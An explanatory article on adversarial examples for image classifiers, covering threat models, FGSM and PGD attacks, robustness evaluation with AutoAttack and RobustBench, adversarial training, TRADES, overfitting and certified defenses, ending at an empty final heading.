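# Adversarial training of image-recognition models and its costs to clean accuracy and fairness

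## What is an adversarial example, and how is robustness measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a classifier mislabels it. The alteration is often too slight for a person to notice. The main defense is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on such pictures. It makes classifiers much harder to fool, but they usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and the protection is uneven across kinds of object and groups of people.

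Christian Szegedy and colleagues described this weakness in neural networks in 2013. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) noted that there were more than 3,000 papers on the subject, but that it was often unclear which of the proposed defenses worked. Much of this confusion arose because robustness is harder to measure than it seems.

### Scores, losses and gradients

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 values in all. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to a range of 0 to 1. A change of 8/255 is therefore eight steps on the original scale.

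The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The standard softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss measures how wrong the output is. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1.

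Standard training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, meaning how fast the loss changes with each weight, and then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to the pixels. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels slightly to increase the loss.

### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each of the 3,072 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. It labels the picture "cat" if the total is positive and "not a cat" if it is negative. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain picture of a cat scores 0.5.

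An attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. The best plan is to lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. A single such change moves the score by about 0.0003, which is nothing. But all 3,072 changes push the same way, and together they move it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. The score falls from 0.5 to −0.46, and the cat is no longer a cat. (In a real picture some values already sit at 0 or 1 and cannot move further, so the shift would be a little smaller.)

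Random noise of the same size does far less harm. If each value goes up or down by 8/255 on the toss of a coin, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.02.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that many small pixel changes can add up to a large change in a model's score. If a linear model has n inputs with weights of average size m, and each input can change by at most ε, the score can move by ε·m·n. The possible movement therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes more. In the paper's test, a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

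They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, but this is contested. According to *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), networks are markedly less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption behind the explanation. The arithmetic above holds for linear models and is a helpful intuition for deep networks, but it doesn't fully explain their vulnerability.

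### The threat model

A claim that a classifier is "robust" means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that if a defense has no threat model, claims about it are either impossible to disprove or trivially easy to disprove.

In most of this research the goal is any wrong label at all, and the capability is a perturbation budget, written ε, which caps the size of the change. There are three common ways to measure that size:

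- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

The choice of norm can determine whether an attack succeeds. The linear cat classifier fails under an L∞ budget of 8/255, but an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can move its score by only 0.28, and one with an L1 budget of 12 by only 0.12, so the picture keeps its label in both cases. However, an L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one pixel value by half its range, which an L∞ budget of 8/255 forbids, so L∞ is not the harsher norm in general.

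Most research in the field uses three collections of labeled pictures. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, including cats, deer, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000. The L∞ budgets below, and the L2 budgets for the two CIFAR sets, come from Croce and colleagues. The other budgets are the reference values in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026).

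| Dataset | Typical input size | Classes | L∞ budget | L2 budget | L1 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 pixels | 10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 pixels | 100 | 8/255 | 0.5 | none in common use |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 pixels | 1,000 | 4/255 | 3.0 | 40 |

Researchers pick budgets small enough that the correct label should stay the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly gray. Small norm budgets exclude many changes a real attacker might make, such as rotating the picture or shifting its colors.

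Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the model's answers, and some attackers fall between the two. White-box testing is the most common. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that this is because it permits the strongest attacks and because a defense that relies on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret.

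### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the attack on the linear classifier carried over to a network. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it. For a picture x with correct label y, it runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus.
3. Add ε to each value where the sign is plus and subtract ε where it is minus.
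4. Clip any value that has left the valid range, a step that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) spells out.

The altered picture is x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). For a linear two-class model, this is exactly the worst change that an L∞ budget allows. For a deep network, it is only an estimate of the worst change, because the gradient at the original picture may poorly predict the loss at the end of the step.

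Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and checks the gradient again at each one. (It climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slight misnomer.) For an L∞ budget:

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to that limit, and clip it to the valid range.
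5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. To check whether PGD was missing much, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, with no outliers, which led the team to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Later tests gave less support to that conjecture when PGD ran with a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

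### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Under the ideal definition, a picture counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every change within the budget.

A network's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 against several attacks, all with the same perturbation budget. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. When the attacker had no access to the network and instead ran PGD on a separately trained copy, accuracy was 64.2%. When that copy had gone through standard training only, accuracy was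 86.0%, nearly the same as on clean images.

The lowest of these figures is the closest to the ideal quantity, but it is still only an upper bound, because an attack can miss a harmful change that a better attack would find. Computing the true figure exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no allowed change can fool the model on a given picture, but Croce and colleagues note that these bounds are often far below the real robustness.

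Measured robustness can be far higher than true robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested one CIFAR-10 defense against PGD variants that used different loss functions. The defended model still classified 89.48% of images correctly under the variant with the cross-entropy loss, but 0% under a variant with another loss.

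Croce and Hein traced one cause of such failures to the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the probability for the correct class is so close to one that the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can produce this state without changing any of its answers. Croce and Hein showed the effect on a model that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. Nearly all the gradient entries were zero, and PGD was useless until they divided the scores by a constant, after which the model's apparent robustness dropped sharply.

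### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far;
- the same method with a loss that depends on ratios between scores, so that multiplying every score by a constant has no effect;
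- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label;
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and uses no gradients at all.

A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 published models that don't use randomness. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell comparatively little, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

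Recent models also show higher accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four robust ImageNet classifiers at the usual budget of 4/255. The best, a large Swin network, had an accuracy of 79.7% on clean images, 63.9% under 100 steps of PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack. ResNet-101, an older design, scored 71.0%, 46.5% and 42.2%, so PGD alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by more than four points.

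RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It uses the L∞ budgets in the table above and, for CIFAR-10, also an L2 budget of 0.5, but it has no L1 ranking. Its organizers admit only models with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimization loop inside the classifier, because defenses that break these rules tend to obstruct attacks without becoming more robust. They also welcome attacks tailored to a single defense. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack finds noticeably more errors than the gradient-based attacks, a sign that the gradients are misleading. One model that raised this concern had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, but its accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% under Square Attack with 30 restarts.

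The leaderboard has no ordinary models for comparison, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), so it cannot by itself show how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust. Some papers also run a reduced version of the test. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and used a quarter of the test images, and its accuracies were about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's.

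### How testing stands in 2026

AutoAttack, now several years old, measures how many images a model still classifies correctly under attack at a single ε. Newer work measures how accuracy falls as ε grows. It also tries to compare attacks fairly because, as *AttackBench* (2024) documents, new attacks tend to beat earlier ones in tests where the attacks are tuned differently and allowed different numbers of queries to the model.

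Scionis and colleagues built on that comparison. They combined attacks that search for the smallest change that makes a model misclassify each picture, so a single evaluation gives a curve of robust accuracy against ε. They chose the combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, allowing up to 12,000 passes through the network per picture.

At the standard L∞ budgets, the new ensembles were at least as strong as AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models, and AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. Under L2, the new ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13, by an average of 1.5 points, and lowered one ImageNet model's measured robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. So the L∞ figures reported in most of the literature appear accurate to within a fraction of a point, at least against known attacks, while some L2 figures are too high.

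Rankings are less stable. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε and re-ranked the models with AutoAttack, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under L∞. A small lead at 8/255 is therefore weak evidence that one model is more robust than another at other budgets. However, the new ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, so a defense that hides its gradients could appear more robust than it is. AutoAttack includes Square Attack to catch such defenses.

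Robust accuracy, even if measured perfectly, covers only a model's stability within the perturbation budget. Reznik and colleagues generated pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. A given model matched people's choices about half the time, no better than chance, on pictures made to set it against another model. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

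### Two meanings of fairness

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show who or what is protected, and papers use "fairness" for two different things. Croce and colleagues use it for differences between object classes. For example, a model may withstand attacks on images of cars far better than attacks on images of cats. A common summary of this class-wise disparity is worst-class robust accuracy, which is the robust accuracy for the least protected class.

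Group disparity is a difference in error rates between groups of people, or between other subgroups that cut across the classes. A model that sorts portraits into "glasses" and "no glasses" could be equally accurate on both labels and still fail more often on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones. Class-wise figures would not show this difference, and CIFAR-10 cannot be used to measure it because its classes cover animals and vehicles but not people.

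## How does adversarial training work?

At each step of adversarial training, the computer alters a batch of training pictures to fool the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the altered pictures. It alters the next batch to fool the updated network.

### The min-max objective

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each picture with the highest loss that an attacker could cause:

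minimize over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and δ is the attacker's change. S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, and E is the average over the data. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the most harmful change while the weights are held fixed. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights for which even that change does little harm. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on them from 1939.

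The objective covers every attack within the budget. With the cross-entropy loss, a loss below 0.69 means the network gives the correct class a probability above one half. So if the true inner maximum for a picture is below 0.69, no allowed change can make the network mislabel it, whatever method the attacker uses.

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula, because an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can lower the score of the correct answer by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For the linear cat classifier, a budget of 8/255 cuts the cat picture's score from 0.5 to −0.46. Adversarial training computes the loss from −0.46, so this picture adds a lot to the loss even though the classifier gets the clean version right. Training can reduce the loss by raising the clean score or by shrinking the weights, which makes each pixel change move the score less.

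### One training step

Deep networks have no such formula, so the computer has to search for a harmful change. One step of training runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their labels, for example 128 of them.
2. Move each picture to a random point within the budget.
3. Run PGD on each picture against the current weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps.
4. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels. An altered cat is still a cat.
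5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.

The computer then discards the altered pictures, because they were made to fool the old weights. It alters the next batch to fool the new weights.

Step 5 treats each altered picture as fixed, even though changing the weights would also change which alteration is worst. Mądry and colleagues justified this shortcut with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization. If the loss is smooth and the altered picture is the true maximizer, the gradient at that picture shows how to adjust the weights to lower the worst-case loss. Neither condition fully holds, because common network components have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In practice, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, which suggests the shortcut works well enough.

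The network also has to be large. To resist an L∞ attack, it must assign the same label throughout a small box around each picture, and a boundary that separates boxes is more complicated than one that separates points. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks assigned the same label to every picture, although standard training made the same designs accurate. For CIFAR-10, the team made the layers ten times wider.

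### Why the inner maximum is only an estimate

The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and PGD climbs only one of them. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The loss that PGD reaches is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a stronger attack can still fool a network that does well against PGD in training.

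When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from different points, it reached very similar losses each time, so it matters little for training which peak it climbs. They ran PGD only once per picture in each pass through the data, since the picture would get a new random starting point in the next pass.

### What it costs to train

Each PGD step runs the images forward through the network and then works backward to get the gradient for the pixels. This takes about as much computation as a whole update in standard training, which makes the same two passes to get the gradient for the weights. An update with K attack steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as a standard update. With ten steps, a training run that would normally take one day takes about eleven. The steps cannot run in parallel because each starts where the last one ended.

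Published estimates agree with this count. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) estimates that training with ten attack steps takes ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower, and pointed to newer methods that remove most of the extra time. The shortcut that needs the least computation is to train on a single attack step, but this training can collapse and leave the network with almost no resistance to PGD. An adversarially trained network classifies pictures as fast as any other of its size.

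### TRADES: splitting the error in two

The training objective of Mądry and colleagues has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues added such a setting in their TRADES method, which starts from a simple way to divide a classifier's mistakes.

A picture counts as a robust error if any allowed change, including no change at all, leads to a wrong answer. This can happen in two ways. Either the classifier already mislabels the clean picture, or it labels the clean picture correctly but the decision boundary, where its answer changes, lies within the attacker's reach. No picture falls into both groups, so the shares add up:

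robust error = clean error + boundary error

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, had a clean error of 12.7% and a robust error of at least 54.2%, measured with twenty steps of PGD. Its boundary error was therefore at least 41.5%, which means that most of its failures under attack were on images it classified correctly without the attack.

Zhang and colleagues built a toy example in which clean error and robust error conflict. Each input is a single number between 0 and 1. They cut this range into segments of length ε and labeled them negative and positive in turn. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has a clean error of zero, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always outputs "positive" has a clean error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its output. The second classifier therefore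 has the lower robust error, even though it ignores its input. The example proves that a conflict is possible, but real photographs of cats and trucks may lie much further apart than points in neighboring segments.

To train a network, Zhang and colleagues needed something smoother than a count of errors, because a tiny change to the weights usually changes no answers and so gives no gradient. The loss they used, in the notation now common, is:

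cross-entropy( f(x), y ) + β · max over x′ within the budget of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities for the clean picture and f(x′) is the list for the altered one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p · log(p/q) over the classes, where p is the clean probability and q the altered one. It is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The cross-entropy term trains the model to classify clean pictures correctly, the KL term trains it to keep its predictions stable under attack, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

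Suppose a network gives a clean cat picture a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and an attack moves both to 0.5. The cross-entropy term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.37. With β = 1 the total loss is about 0.47, and with β = 6 it is about 2.31, nearly all of it from the divergence. At β = 0 the method is standard training. As β grows without limit, the best solution is to give the same answer for every picture, like the classifier that always answers "positive".

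The attack inside TRADES also differs from that of Mądry and colleagues. It searches for the picture whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of the clean picture, without using the correct label. Pictures without labels can therefore contribute to the KL term. PGD cannot start at the clean picture, where the divergence is zero and has no slope, so Zhang and colleagues first add a little random noise.

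The paper proves, for two classes, that a loss of this form bounds how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible clean error, and that no tighter bound holds for all kinds of data. The ten-class loss extends this one by analogy, and PGD only estimates the maximum it contains, so the theory supports the design but does not guarantee the result.

The original CIFAR-10 results, for an L∞ budget of about 8/255, were:

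| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

Raising β from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy by about 7.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 3.7 points. On a smaller network, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and increased accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6%. These figures are dated, and researchers have since varied β on much stronger models.

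### Robust overfitting

TRADES appeared to be ahead partly because of when its training stopped. Standard training can usually continue safely long after the network fits its training pictures perfectly, because accuracy on new pictures tends to hold steady or improve. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that this does not hold for adversarial training.

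They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tested the network throughout its training. After 100 passes through the data they reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Robust accuracy on test pictures soon peaked at 56.8%, then fell to 48.6% by the end. Over the same period, the loss on adversarial versions of the training pictures kept improving. The network was fitting the neighborhoods of its own training pictures ever more closely, in a way that did not carry over to new ones. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it in every dataset they tried. Their results for L∞ attacks, converted here from error rates to accuracies, include SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers:

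| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The drop also appeared under L2 attacks, though on CIFAR-10 it was only 2.7 points. Wider networks reached higher peaks but also declined afterward. Lowering the learning rate more gradually produced a smoother decline from a lower peak. Rice and colleagues could not fully explain the effect with existing theories of overfitting.

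Early stopping also changed how TRADES compared with plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4%. They then stopped plain adversarial training at its best point, using the same network design and attack, and got 57.7%, slightly above the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. But TRADES may still do better in some settings. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared the two losses on 40 pretrained networks and six datasets. TRADES did better overall across clean, attacked and naturally corrupted pictures, and the difference was significant for large models.

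The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training pictures, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the weights that scored best. With a ResNet-18 network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test pictures, almost the same as the 53.3% they got by using the test pictures themselves to choose the weights. They also tried common methods for reducing ordinary overfitting, such as penalizing large weights, blanking out a patch of each picture (cutout) or blending pairs of pictures (mixup). When training ran to the end, none of these beat early stopping. Cutout came closest, at 51.2%.

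Weight averaging is another common remedy. The final network uses an average of the weights from many points in training, which evens out some of the fluctuation between updates. Its separate effect is often hard to isolate because researchers tend to combine it with other improvements. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, describe one leading method that used weight averaging together with ten million synthetic images. They left both out of their own experiments to compare the loss functions alone.

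More data helped most in the tests by Rice and colleagues. They added 500,000 unlabeled pictures and labeled them with a standard classifier. With early stopping, robust accuracy reached 59.8%, compared with 53.7% for the best method without the extra pictures, which was mixup with early stopping. Without early stopping, training with the extra pictures averaged only 52.9% and varied widely from one pass to the next, so choosing when to stop was important even with more data.

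### Why this defense lasted

Adversarial training is costly and imperfect, but most of its early rivals turned out to give little or no protection. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of them mainly hid the gradient: the harmful pictures still existed, but attacks such as PGD could not find their way to them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They found three ways in which a defense can hide the gradient:

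- **The gradient is missing or wrong.** Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the string as it was, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's answers and a smooth substitute to compute the gradients. The defense, combined with adversarial training, had a reported accuracy of 80%. Their attack cut it to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.
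- **The gradient is random.** Another defense resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one version was a poor guide to the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random versions. Accuracy fell from 32.8%, under the strongest attack that the defense's inventors had tried, to zero.
- **The gradient vanishes or explodes.** PixelDefend used a second network to clean up each picture before classifying it. The chain of calculations was so long that the gradient became useless by the time it reached the pixels. With a simple approximation of the clean-up step, Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%.

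Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy in the same study. It adds nothing between the attacker and the network, so the attacker gets accurate gradients and PGD works as intended. The network withstands the attack because its predictions actually change less within the perturbation budget.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of a hidden gradient: a single-step attack beats one with many steps, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or accuracy stays above zero however large a change the attacker may make to the image. Mądry and colleagues had already run all these checks. Their CIFAR-10 network passed the comparisons between attacks, and two years later it lost only three points under AutoAttack.

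### Certified defenses

Certified defenses can prove that a network resists every allowed change to a picture, which testing against known attacks cannot do. Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the inner maximum, often by tracking the range of values that each part of the network could take under any allowed change. Kaulen and colleagues report that the resulting networks generally do far worse on clean pictures than ordinary ones, and that progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has stalled. Randomized smoothing instead adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the network's most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that no change with an L2 length below R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)) can alter that answer. Here σ is the noise level, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the top two answers, and Φ⁻¹ is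 the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5 and the shares are 90% and 10%, R is 0.64. The shares are estimated from samples, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of error. On ImageNet, the method certified 37% of pictures at a radius of 1.0, with a clean accuracy of 57%. According to *RRISE* (2026), it can take 100,000 noisy copies per picture, or more than 1,500 hours of processor time for 50,000 pictures. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the sampling by using a network whose scores cannot change faster than the picture does. However, at the same radius it certifies only 22.4% of ImageNet pictures, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%.

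## Why does training against one attack give little protection against others?

An adversarially trained network can fail when an attacker searches the set of changes covered in training with a different method. A network trained on FGSM, for example, may have no resistance to PGD at the same perturbation budget. Adversarially trained networks can also fail when the attacker makes a change outside that set, such as rotating the picture. Training on many steps of PGD largely protects against other ways of searching the set, but it protects much less against changes outside the set, because the training objective doesn't include them.

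### How one-step training collapses

Training on FGSM is tempting because the attack needs only one gradient per picture, so an update costs about twice as much as in standard training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it can work nearly as well as PGD training or fail completely, depending on small details. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for an L∞ budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD, restarted ten times:

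| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean picture, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
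| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Wong and colleagues called the failure catastrophic overfitting. It can happen within a single pass through the data, whereas robust overfitting is a slow decline over many passes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, observed it in a CIFAR-10 network. Around the 23rd pass, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so testing with FGSM alone would have made the network look far more robust.

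The collapse happens because FGSM takes a single step, which gives the worst possible change only if the gradient stays the same all the way to the edge of the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each clean picture with the gradient at a random point nearby, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. During the collapse, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The gradient varied so much around each picture that the FGSM step no longer led to a harmful change, although such changes still existed and PGD found them. The result resembles defenses that hide their gradients, but here the effect was unintended.

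Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the same collapse even in a network with one layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. When they set that filter to zero, the average cosine rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find any filter responsible for the collapse.

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every pixel value changed by the full budget, which removed that variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. They argue instead that a random start makes the average change shorter, and that the gradient is more reliable over short distances. A step of 10/255 from a random point, clipped back into the budget, is on average about as long as a plain FGSM step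 of 7/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM with that shorter step reached 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

A random start therefore only postpones the problem. In the same experiments, it kept FGSM training working up to a budget of 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about the 20th pass to the 70th.

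Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty to the loss when gradients at nearby points differ in direction. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, though training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. Many faster fixes have since been proposed, but according to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), they do not adequately explain why the collapse happens. Two-step PGD training can also collapse at large budgets, while FGSM training on ImageNet did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. Networks should therefore be tested with a much stronger search than the one used to train them.

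### The geometry of the budgets

Even a perfect search covers only the set it searches. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with its 3,072 pixel values, the usual L∞, L2 and L1 budgets allow very different changes:

| Change to the picture | Largest single change (L∞) | Euclidean length (L2) | Sum of changes (L1) | Allowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 | L∞ only |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | L2 and L1 |
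| 24 values by 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.45 | 12 | L1 only |
| A patch of 5 by 5 pixels, every value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.33 | 37.5 | none |
| *Usual budget* | *0.031* | *0.5* | *12* | |

The L∞ and L2 budgets each allow changes that the other forbids. The L∞ budget lets an attacker change all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 at once. That change has an L2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. The L2 budget lets an attacker change a single pixel value by 0.5, which is about 16 times the L∞ limit.

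The L∞ and L2 budgets overlap little. A network that resisted every change within the L∞ budget would be guaranteed to resist L2 changes only up to a length of 0.031, a sixteenth of the L2 budget. One that resisted every change within the L2 budget would be guaranteed to resist L∞ changes only up to 2.3/255.

A network could do better than these guarantees, but the linear cat classifier shows that making a model more resistant to attacks in one norm can make it less resistant to attacks in another. That classifier spreads small weights over all 3,072 pixel values. The L∞ attack lowers its score for the cat picture from 0.5 to −0.46, but the L2 and L1 attacks fail.

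Now take a second classifier that uses only 100 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.12 in size, and suppose that it also gives the picture a score of 0.5. The most harmful attacks, if no pixel value runs into the end of its range, do the following:

- Under L∞, the score falls by 100 × 0.12 × 8/255, or 0.38. The picture is still a cat.
- Under L2, the attacker changes each of the 100 values by 0.05. The score falls by 0.60, and the attack succeeds.
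- Under L1, the attacker changes 24 of the values by 0.5. The score falls by 1.44, and the attack succeeds easily.

Adversarial training with the L∞ budget would favor the second classifier on this picture because its worst-case score is higher. That score is higher only because the classifier relies on fewer pixels, which also makes it easier to fool with a few large changes.

Moving the picture exceeds the norm limits by even more. Where a black region meets a white one, shifting the picture by one pixel changes the values along the edge by 1, about 32 times the L∞ limit, even though it looks like the same picture to a person. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) scaled, rotated and shifted every CIFAR-10 test picture and found that none of the results stayed within the usual norm limits.

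### What happens when the attack changes

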